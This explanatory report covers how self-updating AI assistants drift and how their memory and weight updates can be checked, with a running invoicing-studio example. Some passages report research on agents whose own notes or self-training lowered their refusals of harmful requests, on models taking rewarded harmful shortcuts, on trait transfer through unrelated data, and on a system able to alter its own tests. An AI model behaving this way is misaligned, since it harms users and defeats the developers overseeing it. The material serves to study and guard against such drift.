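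They also calculate how far the weights can move in the worst case. With a method that ignores earlier edits, each change can be about as large as the last, so the total can grow in proportion to the number of edits. AlphaEdit takes past edits into account and makes smaller and smaller changes. If the changes have sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, 10,000 of them add up to at most about 9.8, compared with 10,000 for changes of constant size 1. With the batch-equivalent method, the limit doesn't grow at all. AlphaEdit's slower growth helps explain why it outperformed MEMIT, but not why it still failed by 2,000 edits, because a limit on the size of the changes reveals little about which abilities they damage.

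Other recent methods have kept working over longer sequences of edits. *MEMOIR* (2025) spreads edits across different parts of a separate memory module and activates only the parts relevant to each question. Its paper reports tests of up to 15,000 edits made one at a time. UltraEdit and RLEdit, also from 2025, handled 20,000 edits in 200 steps of 100.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *More Edits, More Stable* that UltraEdit and RLEdit depend on the same component, which they call lifelong normalisation. Before each edit, it rescales the training signal using the mean and standard deviation of all the signals so far. For example, if earlier signals averaged 4 with a standard deviation of 2, a new signal of 10 becomes (10 − 4)/2 = 3. Performance collapsed when the researchers removed this component.

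They also found that the methods did better on the second half of a sequence if they had already processed the first half, because they had better estimates of the mean and standard deviation. Ma and colleagues prove that the changes then overlap less and less, so they interfere less. But their proof assumes that each batch of edits comes from one fixed distribution and that the signals shift more and more slowly. Both assumptions could fail at a firm whose clients all switch to electronic invoicing in the same month.

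| Method | Length of sequence | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT (2023) | 10,000 edits | Failed after 2,000 |
| AlphaEdit (2025) | 10,000 edits | Better than MEMIT, but also failed after 2,000 |
| MEMOIR (2025) | 15,000 edits, one at a time | Outperformed earlier methods |
| UltraEdit and RLEdit (2025) | 20,000 edits, 100 per step | Resilient, but collapsed without normalisation |
| RoSE (2026) | 40 edits | Declined on one of two models |

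The last row comes from *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), which edited several facts about the same subject and tested whether models could use them when following instructions. Its own method, RoSE, scored 67.3 per cent overall on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after 20 edits and 59.2 per cent after 40. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RoSE still led the other methods after 40 edits, with 64.9 per cent. These figures aren't comparable with the results for thousands of edits, which rely on different facts and tests, but they suggest that a model can keep answering direct questions about edited facts for much longer than it can use those facts reliably.

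Learning new facts exactly also conflicts with preserving everything else. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) points out that complete preservation would need an ever-growing set of constraints. Its method, RLSEdit, instead uses adjustable penalties that allow small errors in both the new facts and the preserved knowledge.

A developer can avoid the build-up in the weights by storing the facts elsewhere. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) describes LightEdit, which retrieves relevant facts, adds them to the question and lowers the probability of the model's old answer. Jung, Lee and Lim report better results than existing lifelong editing methods on three benchmarks.

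### Agents that train on their own experience

An agent that trains on its own experience can drift in a more complicated way, because each version of the model produces the lessons for the next. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this over three rounds in *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*. Their agents answered research questions using web search and other tools. In each round, a model summarised the agent's attempts as written lessons. The agent, with these lessons in its context, then acted as the teacher in context distillation, and the trained student became the next round's agent.

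The researchers varied how the teacher saw the lessons. In "global injection", it had all of them in its context throughout the task. In "step-wise injection", a model chose the relevant lessons at each step. For the studio, step-wise injection would mean showing the assistant "look up the PO number" when it starts an invoice and "check the total" just before it sends the invoice.

The experiments also varied which model made the training attempts. In the on-policy version, the student tried the task without the lessons and the teacher corrected each step. In the off-policy version, the teacher tried the task with the lessons, and the student trained on the successful attempts.

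The table shows the percentage of WebWalkerQA questions that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 answered correctly after each round, without lessons in its context. Before training, the model scored 16.6 per cent. DeepSeek-V4 is a larger model from another developer.

| Lessons written by | Lessons shown | Attempts by | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | All at once | Teacher | 21.0 | 18.7 | 8.5 |
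| The agent | Step by step | Teacher | 29.0 | 28.5 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | All at once | Teacher | 25.9 | 31.0 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | All at once | Student | 29.0 | 22.5 | 19.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Step by step | Teacher | 30.6 | 30.7 | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Step by step | Student | 35.0 | 32.4 | 31.5 |

When the agent was shown all its own lessons at once (global injection), it improved in the first round but ended at about half its original score. Better lessons from DeepSeek-V4 only delayed the collapse by a round. Selecting lessons for each step (step-wise injection) prevented it, even when the agent wrote and selected the lessons itself. On GAIA, a test of general research questions, the agent scored 13.6 per cent before training. With its own lessons, it finished at 6.5 per cent under global injection and 24.6 per cent under step-wise injection.

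One symptom of the collapse was that the agent answered without using any tools. By the third round, a model trained with global injection did this 63.8 per cent of the time, while one trained with step-wise injection never did. Chen and colleagues suggest that a teacher given advice about finishing a task too early becomes more likely to answer at once, and the student learns to do the same.

The collapse also made the agent a worse teacher. In the self-taught case with global injection, the model scored 19.9 per cent with lessons in its context after the first round and 9.0 per cent after the second. It had become less able to use written advice, so it had less to pass on to the next student. With step-wise injection, it scored 32.1 and 31.3 per cent.

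The content of the lessons also mattered. Lessons tied to particular attempts helped in the first round, but performance later fell below that of the untrained model. Nearly 94 per cent of these lessons contained details specific to one question or subject, and 74 per cent contained a web address. Lessons that stated general principles lasted longer. This is a problem when an assistant's most useful knowledge is specific, like the hospital's rule, and it is another reason to keep such facts in notes.

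Chen and colleagues recommend off-policy training, which seems to conflict with the finding in *Retaining by Doing* that on-policy data reduces forgetting. But the two studies measured different things, since Chen and colleagues tested research skills over several rounds and didn't track unrelated abilities. Their off-policy examples also came from a copy of the same model, with failures filtered out.

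The results support step-wise selection much more strongly than off-policy training. With step-wise lessons, on-policy training fell only from 35.0 to 31.5, which was still nearly double the original score. With global injection, on-policy training finished ahead of off-policy training, 19.9 to 12.8. Three rounds of web research with models of 4 and 8 billion weights are too few to show that the recipe would remain stable for a year.

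### Safety loss from memory and self-training

An agent can improve at its work and still become less safe. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" for cases where an agent's own updates lead to unintended and possibly harmful behaviour.

In one experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing real software faults and writing down strategies that worked. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs. Without the strategies, it refused 99.4 per cent of the requests. With them in its context, it refused 54.4 per cent, and the success rate of the harmful requests rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Its weights hadn't changed. The researchers compared the strategies only with an empty memory, so it's unclear how much of the drop in refusals came from these particular strategies and how much any long block of coding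 advice would have caused.

Telling the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide for itself raised the refusal rate to 66.9 per cent, a useful gain from one added instruction but far from a full recovery.

A second set of tests gave models a history in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, followed by a request for which the shortcut was wrong. The 40 cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one, a medical assistant that had learned to reassure people suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Several leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the harmful shortcut in more than 60 per cent of cases, and none of the tested models did so without the history. Because the researchers wrote these histories themselves, the result shows how models respond to a misleading record, but not how often a working agent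 would build one up.

Shao and colleagues ran a longer simulation in which the record developed over 100 rounds of customer service, and they tested the agent on ten requests every ten rounds. The agent remained stable until round 60, when its safety suddenly declined. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to associate refunds with high ratings. The rewriting model above would not capture this kind of change, because it assumes small, independent errors, whereas here a single rewarded mistake seems to have altered how the agent treated later customers.

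Self-training produced a more gradual decline. The researchers used Absolute Zero to train two 7-billion-weight models on programming tasks that the models wrote themselves. Over 200 steps, both became less safe on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, even when the practice tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one Absolute Zero model's share of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before self-training.

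This may have little to do with the model writing its own tasks. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, ten training examples that the model had not chosen were enough to remove its refusals. A fair test would train a second model for the same number of steps on harmless tasks written by people. Either way, Absolute Zero's checker rewards correct code and does not reward the model for keeping its refusals.

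### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering the training data may not stop behavioural drift either. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's preferences from data that appears unrelated to them, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They then removed anything that referred to the animal and trained a student model on the remaining numbers. The student named the teacher's animal as its favourite more often than a control student did. They found similar effects when the training data was code or written reasoning, and when the teacher had harmful tendencies instead of an animal preference.

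Their explanation relies on the teacher and student starting from the same weights, as the two-weight model can illustrate. Suppose both start at (1, 1), and the "favourite animal" question is the input (0, 1), to which both answer 1. Training the teacher to answer 2 changes its weights to (1, 2). On the unrelated input (1, 1), the teacher now outputs 3 and the student outputs 2. Training the student to output 3 moves its weights to (1.5, 1.5). Its answer to the animal question is now 1.5, halfway to the teacher's, although it never trained on that question.

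A student that starts at (3, 1) also gives 1 on the animal question, but it outputs 4 on the unrelated input. Training it to output 3 on that input moves it to (2.5, 0.5), so its answer to the animal question moves away from the teacher's.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect with Qwen2.5-7B. It was weaker in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Their most striking result involved politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher prompted to favour Donald Trump, Qwen named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control. The effect wasn't uniform even in Qwen, which became less likely to name a few of the animals after training on their numbers.

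It was hard to tell from the numbers which model had produced them. In one check, a simple classifier trained to tell a teacher's sequences from the control's scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. A person reading the data would probably do no better.

Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that it depends on low-rank modules (LoRA). In their tests, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. A Qwen student trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with its standard opening instructions and 12.9 per cent without them, compared with 8.9 per cent for the untrained model.

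Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found a counterexample to the claim about low-rank modules. In Pythia-160M, a very small model, preferences transferred even when training adjusted all the weights. They also transferred between models with different starting weights, training data or architectures. Transfer therefore does not require a shared base, but a shared base makes a large difference. With the same base, 97 per cent of students showed a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase was 35.3 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, the figures were 19 per cent and 0.8 points.

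Models can pass on skills as well as simple preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), student models trained on a teacher's unrelated data became better at counting letters, with accuracy rising from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent in the strongest case. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits often increased too, sometimes by more than the teacher's own trait. A test that measures only the expected trait could therefore miss the largest change.

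This effect is most likely when the teacher and student are versions of the same model, as they are in self-training. Tang and colleagues also observed it in on-policy distillation, which seems to limit forgetting but can still pass on an unwanted trait.

A bad note could affect a model's weights through the training data the model writes. Suppose a studio's assistant writes practice invoices with a note in its context saying that clients are happiest when it waives fees. Training on those invoices might make the model somewhat more likely to waive fees, even if none of them mentions a fee. The experiments on subliminal learning used deliberately strong prompts, so a single note might have no measurable effect. If it did have one, deleting the note afterwards would not remove the tendency from the weights.

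## Why is it hard to verify knowledge that a system rewrites itself?

Suppose the studio's owner wants to know what the assistant changed over the weekend. If it rewrote its memory file, she can compare the old and new versions. If it trained its weights, the developer can list every change precisely, but she can't tell from the list how the assistant will now lay out a hospital invoice. Changes to the memory file are easier to check, though not as easy as they look.

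### Checking a changed note

The note "Hospital: PO number first, date second" is clear, but the owner has to trace it to its source to check whether the hospital ever asked for this.

*Memory Is a Derivation* tested such traces on 400 notes that two memory systems had written from long conversations. The cited passages were not enough to support 42.5 per cent of the notes in one collection and 51 per cent in the other. A wider search of the earlier conversation found support for about 60 per cent of these notes, so a reviewer who relied on the citations would have thrown out many notes that had support. About a fifth of all the notes still lacked support after the search. Models made most of these judgements, although human reviewers agreed with 96 per cent of a sample.

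One unsupported note combined details from two separate passages of a conversation: a woman hoped to set up a sports academy, and she had supportive friends. According to the note, she was already building the academy and her friends were backing the project.

Repeated rewriting seems to make notes less accurate. When the model Gemma first wrote its notes, 8 per cent of them changed the timing of an event and 16 per cent changed its status, for example from planned to done. By the fourth round of rewriting, the figures were 70 and 78 per cent. The set of notes also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole rise.

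A note can lose its provenance, the record of where it came from, while its text stays intact. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes consolidation software that rebuilt each merged note's record from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including the number of experiences that supported the note. The system in *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) avoids this by giving a merged note the source pointers of both the old note and the new evidence. These pointers are useful only while the original sources are kept.

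A note can also be accurate and well sourced but rest on a reason that no longer holds. Suppose the assistant records that the owner approved an invoice template, and she approved it because it met the hospital's rules at the time. If the rules change, the record of her approval is still true, but the assistant shouldn't rely on it. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) had agents record what each verdict depended on and check those conditions later. This was nearly as safe as checking everything and took 37 per cent fewer verification calls in the main test. The method works only if the agent records the right reasons.

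Even a perfect trace doesn't show how the model will use the note. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests when its context included its own notes on fixing software. A reviewer checking those notes for false statements could easily have approved every line.

### Checking changed weights

In the two-weight model, the list of weight changes is enough to calculate how any answer will change. If training raises w1 by 2 and leaves w2 alone, the answer to any input changes by 2·x1. In a large network, the effect of a change also depends on the internal representation of each prompt, which depends on the other weights. The developer could print all 65,536 numbers in a rank-8 module, but she would still have to ask the model for an invoice to see how those numbers affect the school's invoices.

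One advantage of weights over notes is that a checksum, a short code computed from a file, can confirm that they haven't changed. If they haven't, yesterday's test results still apply. Gabe Goodhart of IBM thinks trust in current AI relies on this: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." He adds that a model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users. A developer that trains a separate module for each of 200 firms has 200 systems to check.

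### What a clean test result supports

Testing is therefore unavoidable for weights, and for notes too if the owner wants to know what the assistant will do. Suppose the developer runs 3,000 invoices through the updated assistant and finds no mistakes. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result is

(1 − p)^3,000.

If the failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no mistakes in 3,000 trials would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5 per cent. Any higher rate would produce at least one mistake in more than 95 per cent of such tests. So the result supports, at 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000, but not a rate of zero.

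When n tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the developer made the 3,000 requests by rewording each of 30 invoices a hundred times. If the assistant gets either all the versions of an invoice right or all of them wrong, she has really run only 30 tests, and the upper limit is nearly 10 per cent.

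The limit also applies only to cases like those tested. Suppose 1 request in 5,000 involves the client with the nut allergy. A random sample of 3,000 requests has about a 55 per cent chance of containing none of these, and a perfect score on such a sample provides no evidence that the system handles them correctly. The developer can add such cases deliberately, but only if she knows which ones matter.

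Very low failure rates are impractical to verify by testing. Supporting a limit of 1 in a million takes 3 million tests without a failure. A NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that software that lives depend on would need an impractical amount of testing, even if the program stayed the same. Failure-free tests of a fixed program can be added up across days, but a model that trains every night is a new version each morning, and earlier tests can't simply be counted toward it. To claim 1 in 1,000 for each version, the studio's developer would need about 1.1 million tests a year.

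### A year of nightly updates

Small risks per update also add up. Suppose 10 per cent of nightly updates introduce a fault and testing catches nine in ten of them. Each update then has a 1 per cent chance of bringing in a fault that nobody notices. If the nights are independent, the chance of at least one such fault in a year is

1 − 0.99^365 ≈ 97 per cent.

If a system updates itself once a day, one update in ten introduces a fault, and tests catch 90 per cent of faults, the tests would be expected to miss between three and four faults a year. If they caught 99 per cent, the chance of missing at least one fault in a year would still be about 31 per cent. To bring that down to 5 per cent, the chance of an undetected fault in each update would have to be about 1 in 7,100.

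If updates were weekly and each had a 1 per cent chance of being faulty, the chance of at least one faulty update in a year would fall to 41 per cent. But each update may well be riskier, because it would take in seven days of experience. The calculation also includes faults that are repaired before the year ends, whereas the earlier model of repeated rewriting allowed for repairs, and some faults will be trivial. Even so, a developer who accepts a 99 per cent chance that each nightly update is sound should expect several bad updates a year.

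### Tests that stop being independent of the system

A developer can compare every version of a system with one fixed set of tests, but the tests gradually become less useful if the system keeps learning.

The system may learn the tests directly. If the developer tests the working assistant, the test sessions go into the same logs as real ones. Friday's consolidation job may then write notes about the test invoices, or turn them into practice examples. Next week's score would rise even if the assistant had not improved with real clients.

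The score can mislead even when the system has never seen the tests, because the developer uses it to choose between versions. Suppose she trains 20 versions that all get 80 per cent of invoices right in the long run, and tests each on 100 invoices. Chance will make their scores vary by about 4 points, and the best will typically score about 87 per cent. If she keeps that version, she will think the assistant has improved by 7 points when it hasn't improved.

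In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier, made three further-trained versions of it, and picked the one with the best score on a development set. They then compared it with the previous model on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of images. In the first round, the winner was ahead by 11.7 points on the development set and 11.9 on the pool. In the second, the winner was ahead by 0.43 points on the development set but very slightly behind on the pool. The first gain was real, but the second may have appeared only because they picked the highest scorer of three.

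Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, measured how often self-revising agents accept changes that don't improve them. The agents revised their own prompts, memory, tools and workflows for 30 rounds, without changing the model's weights. A "greedy" rule accepted any revision that scored higher on examples from a reused set of 200. When the researchers tested the accepted revisions on 300 separate examples, an average of about 46 per cent were no improvement across three benchmarks and two models.

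The paper's own rule, TRUST, requires stronger evidence and corrects for reused examples, which reduced the figure to about 3 per cent. The greedy agents still improved almost as much, by an average of 23.6 points compared with 24.8 under TRUST, because they also accepted many more of the good revisions. The bad revisions had a larger effect on performance along the way, with the largest drop from an earlier peak averaging 5 points under the greedy rule and almost nothing under TRUST.

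The mathematical guarantee behind TRUST is also much weaker than its results. With the main experiment's settings, the guarantee is that, on average, no more than 30 per cent of accepted revisions will make the agent worse by 10 points or more. It also depends on choosing a suitable correction for reuse, and Gao and colleagues cannot calculate the exact value from the data.

Another option is to restrict what the developer learns from the tests. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposed letting developers query a test set only through an algorithm that doesn't reveal the set itself. This provably prevents the overfitting that comes from choosing each new query in light of earlier results. But the test set can still go out of date. If the hospital moves to an online portal, a set of old invoices will test the wrong thing, however well it is protected.

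### When a model checks its own notes

A developer who can't review every note might ask the model to do it, but whatever misled the model when it wrote a note may mislead it again. Suppose the model misunderstands 20 of every 1,000 instructions and writes a wrong note for each. A checker that missed a tenth of these mistakes at random would let 2 through. If the same ambiguous wording misleads the checker four times out of five, 16 get through.

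Asking a model the same question several times doesn't necessarily help verify what it knows. *KEEPER* (2026) cites work showing that separate samples from language models can contain the same errors. The NASA paper found a similar problem in ordinary software. Engineers had hoped that having separate teams write the same program would improve reliability, but they couldn't justify assuming that the versions would fail independently.

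*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that models failed to improve their reasoning when they relied only on their own judgement. It also cites work in which running the code, or using a search engine or calculator, did help. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023) found that the difficulty was in locating the mistake, since models could correct it once they were given its location. These results are for models from 2023, and newer ones are far better at reasoning.

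Checking a memory is still difficult for more recent models. *Memory Is a Derivation* gave three open models, with about 30 to 70 billion weights, the notes from its audit and asked which ones to store. They accepted 59 to 90 per cent of the unsupported notes, depending on the model and method. Showing them more of the conversation helped them keep good notes but didn't reliably help them reject bad ones. These figures don't separate a model's own notes from those of other models, so they show that checkers are generally lenient but not whether they favour their own work.

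In a controlled version of the test, the supporting facts were spread over several conversations, and one checker caught only about a tenth of the false combinations. The checkers accepted 65 to 88 per cent of the false notes when the supporting facts were plausible, but at most 10 per cent of the same notes when the researchers replaced those facts with irrelevant ones. Checkers therefore seem most likely to accept a false note when its parts are true, and this is the kind of false note that a consolidation job tends to produce when it merges real notes.

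Asking for a more thorough check can cause the opposite error, where models reject valid notes. The researchers took valid notes and had the models verify four extra details, all of them true. Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 93 to 3 per cent and Llama's from 97 to 36, while Qwen's hardly changed.

Once a mistake is in the file, later checks may treat it as established. *KEEPER* calls this "self-consistency bias", meaning that claims that were already wrong in the incoming memory survive each rewrite. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) instructs a judge to look for facts that an update has lost, corrupted or made up, but not to count a fact as made up if the earlier memory supported it. That is a sensible way to grade one night's work, but it can miss inherited mistakes. If Friday's job writes the hospital's rule as a rule for all clients, Saturday's judge won't count the rule as made up, because Friday's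 memory supports it.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, followed this kind of loop over many steps. Their agents answered questions using records from a store, then added their answers to the same store, which never deleted anything. Most runs ended with the store either mostly true or almost entirely false. In one test, a consistency check on new records made the store about 99 per cent false with every model, because the check favoured answers that agreed with most existing records.

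If a system checks its knowledge by majority vote among its own stored records, it can amplify the errors already there. If 60 per cent of the records are false and the check consults five at random, most of the five will be false 68 per cent of the time. The check would then approve false records more often than they occur in the store, making the next vote even more likely to favour them.

Labeling each record with its origin helped only when the label indicated whether the record was true. A label such as "written by the assistant on Friday" may be accurate without making the note any more reliable. The experiments used invented facts and well-known ones such as capital cities, and mostly drew records at random. Searching for records by meaning instead changed the results a great deal, so the experiments don't show how often working assistants end up with stores of false records.

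### Evidence from outside the model

A check is more useful when it relies on something the original mistake couldn't have affected. The game log could be used to correct the false Mt. Moon note because ordinary software had recorded the events as they happened. But a log can only be used to check what happened or what somebody typed, so if the employee named the wrong client on Monday, the transcript of that session contains the same mistake.

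An outside result, such as the hospital accepting an invoice, can test the claim itself. But acceptance is weaker evidence for the words "on the first line" than for the format as a whole, because the hospital might have accepted the number elsewhere. To test whether the number must be on the first line, the studio would need an invoice that puts it somewhere else, and Wednesday's rejected invoice may be one.

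A separate model is useful as a judge to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the assistant and sees different material. It needs the transcript as well as the assistant's summary. Even then, models trained on similar text can miss the same errors. The developer can measure this by adding known errors to a batch of notes, especially the kinds the assistant makes, and counting how many the judge misses.

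Outsiders can also plant false memories. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a system may treat these memories as established facts if it accepts their forged provenance.

### Proof before every change

The strictest way to handle this uncertainty is to allow no change until the system has proved that the change is beneficial. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a theoretical program that works this way. Its initial code contains a method for solving problems, a method for searching for proofs, and axioms that describe the hardware, the code itself, what is known about the environment, and the goal, which he calls utility.

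The machine searches for new code and a proof that switching to it now would give a higher expected utility than leaving the program alone. When it finds both, it makes the switch, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. Leaving the program alone includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so a change that helps today but blocks a larger improvement would fail the test.

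Schmidhuber also points out that the machine has to ignore some real improvements because it can't prove that they are improvements. By Gödel's theorem, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove. With limited time and memory, the machine also misses improvements whose proofs are too long to find.

The studio would find it harder to get the axioms right than to prove the theorem. A proof that tonight's training will improve the assistant's invoices would need a formal description of what the clients will ask for and accept. If that description included the mistaken rule that every client wants a PO number, the machine could validly prove that a harmful change was an improvement.

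Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, abandon proof for a related reason. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system will help. For example, a new testing tool for a coding agent sounds useful but may confuse the model that uses it. Their system instead tries each change and measures the result.

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each of 80 rounds, it picks an agent from the archive. That agent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to produce a new agent. The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, then on more if the results are promising. It keeps any agent that can still edit code, even one that scores worse than its parent, because a worse version can lead to a better one later. The best agent's ancestors included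 two that scored worse than their parents.

The best agent solved 50 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which it had not practised on, so it hadn't merely adapted to one set of tests. Only the code around the model changed, so the experiment doesn't show whether tests can guide repeated changes to a model's weights.

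Zhang and colleagues warn that a system that optimises for benchmarks alone could pick up vulnerabilities or unwanted behaviour that the benchmarks don't measure, and amplify them over successive generations. They found no harmful behaviour in their agents, which ran in an isolated environment. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later design, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on an agent's whole line of descendants. This measure may find better agents, but it still depends on the benchmarks.

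### Statistical evidence in place of proof

The method in *Statistical Gödel Machines* requires less than a proof but more than a simple trial. It accepts a change only if fresh evidence is strong enough, and it limits the chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't help.

One version of the test works like a series of bets. The developer starts with 1 unit of money and compares the old and new assistants on one fresh invoice at a time, staking half the money on the new one. If only the new assistant is right, the money is multiplied by 1.5, and if only the old one is right, it is halved. If the two assistants are equally good, the money stays level on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 40 units is at most 1 in 40. The developer can therefore accept the change once the money reaches 40 units.

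To keep the total risk over all updates to 5 per cent, the target has to rise with each test. One schedule sets it at k(k + 1)/0.05 for the kth test, which is 40 for the first and about 2.7 million for the 365th. The first nightly update would need ten wins in a row to be accepted, and the last of the year would need 37. The system therefore becomes steadily less likely to accept small improvements.

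In a simple numerical task, a rule that adopted any change with a good early result accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5 per cent of 2,000 runs. The statistical method accepted none, though Wu and colleagues note that the upper limit on its true error rate is still about 0.19 per cent. It also ended with slightly better results but needed about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary test of each change, without the shared limit, did just as well with fewer comparisons, so the experiment supports careful testing more than this particular schedule.

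The guarantee also requires that the system can't alter the tests, the program that scores them or the record of how much of the allowed risk has been used, since a system that can change these can always make itself pass. The guarantee covers only the measure the developer chose.

### Comparing a model's internals

A developer could look inside the model to find a change that nobody thought to test for. "Model diffing" compares a network before and after training to find out what the training added. In principle, it can reveal differences that don't show up in the model's answers. In the earlier unlearning example, a model that had lost a fact and one that had merely cancelled it out gave the same answers but had different weights.

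One tool for this, the crosscoder, learns a shared dictionary of directions in the two models' internal representations. Ideally, each direction corresponds to something a person can name, such as hospitals or invoice numbers. If the new model uses a direction the old one doesn't, researchers read the texts that activate it most strongly and try to work out what it represents. They can then strengthen or weaken the direction to test whether it affects the model's behaviour.

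A nightly update is a difficult case because it usually changes very little. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) found in *Delta-Crosscoder* that earlier crosscoders performed poorly on narrow training of this kind. Their version prioritises directions that differ between the original and trained models, and compares both models on matched inputs. They tested it on ten models with 1 to 9 billion weights, deliberately trained to have particular quirks, including false facts and traits passed on by subliminal learning. The method reliably found directions that caused the trained behaviour. It did better than other dictionary-based methods but only matched those that don't use a dictionary.

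That is real progress, and it fits with the finding of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that narrow training can leave visible marks. But a model with one planted quirk is easier to examine than an assistant that has absorbed a week of mixed experience. The researchers also knew what they had planted, so they could tell when they had found it. The studio's developer wouldn't know what to look for, so if she found nothing, she couldn't be sure there was nothing to find.

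A simpler approach uses only the model's outputs. *Diff Mining* (2026) runs the old and new models on the same texts and compares the scores they give to each possible next token. It then ranks the tokens that the new model favors most relative to the old one. If "waive" came near the top after a week of ordinary invoices, the developer would know what to investigate. The ranking could miss a change that appears only in requests from one client if the texts don't include such requests.

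It can also be hard to tell whether training created a feature or the new text activated one the model already had. If nobody had run hospital invoices through the old model, a feature for them might look new when it wasn't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a way to separate the two cases by adapting the dictionary in three steps, first to the old model with the new text, then to the new model with the old text, and finally to the new model with the new text. Only features that first appear in the last step are likely to come from the training.

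Some changes may not involve new directions. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that crosscoders and similar methods assume that new directions can explain the difference between two models. It hypothesizes that models trained to reason differ at a higher level, in when they use abilities they already had. Drift in an assistant could work the same way. The studio's assistant has always been able to waive a fee, so training could change how readily it does so without adding anything to the dictionary.

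The paper instead proposes building the difference between the old and new models from parts that people can interpret, adding them to the old model, and measuring how much of the new model's performance this recovers. If it recovered little, the developer would know that her explanation is incomplete, but even a high recovery would reassure her only about the tasks she measured. To catch slow drift, she would need to compare each new model with one from months earlier as well as with last night's.

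## What checks can be made before and after a system updates itself?

Tests can't show that a self-written update is free of faults, so a developer also needs ways to limit the damage from a bad update and to undo it. The procedure below has seven steps, and several of them depend on an earlier step to provide something to compare with or return to.

### One update, step by step

On Friday night, the studio's assistant is due to merge its hospital notes and train on practice invoices. The developer first saves the current version, which should include the weights, the memory file, the model's standing instructions and the search settings for retrieving notes, because a change to any of these can change an invoice. Saving doesn't detect faults, so if the assistant wrote a false note during Wednesday's session, Friday's saved version will contain it.

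The system then makes its changes to a copy while the assistant keeps using the original. If the update crashes, or wrongly shrinks the memory file to a few lines, no client is affected. But the copy can go out of date while the update runs. If the system copies the file at ten o'clock and an employee corrects the museum's address in the original at eleven, the new version will have the old address unless something merges in the correction.

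The third step is to record provenance. For the merged hospital entry, the record should list the notes it replaced, the sessions they came from, and the model and instructions that produced the entry. For the training, the record should link each practice invoice to the note behind it. A reviewer can then see that the original note mentioned only the hospital and that the merged entry applies to everyone. The record doesn't help if the employee's instruction was mistaken.

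The developer then runs regression tests on both the old and the new version. The tests should cover every existing client's format, as well as behaviour such as whether the assistant waives fees without being asked. They should also check the new rule on hospital invoices, which need a PO number, and school invoices, which don't. The school's invoices would show that the word "hospital" is missing from the rule. The developer needs a minimum score for each client as well as an average. The tests will still miss any fault that nobody thought to look for.

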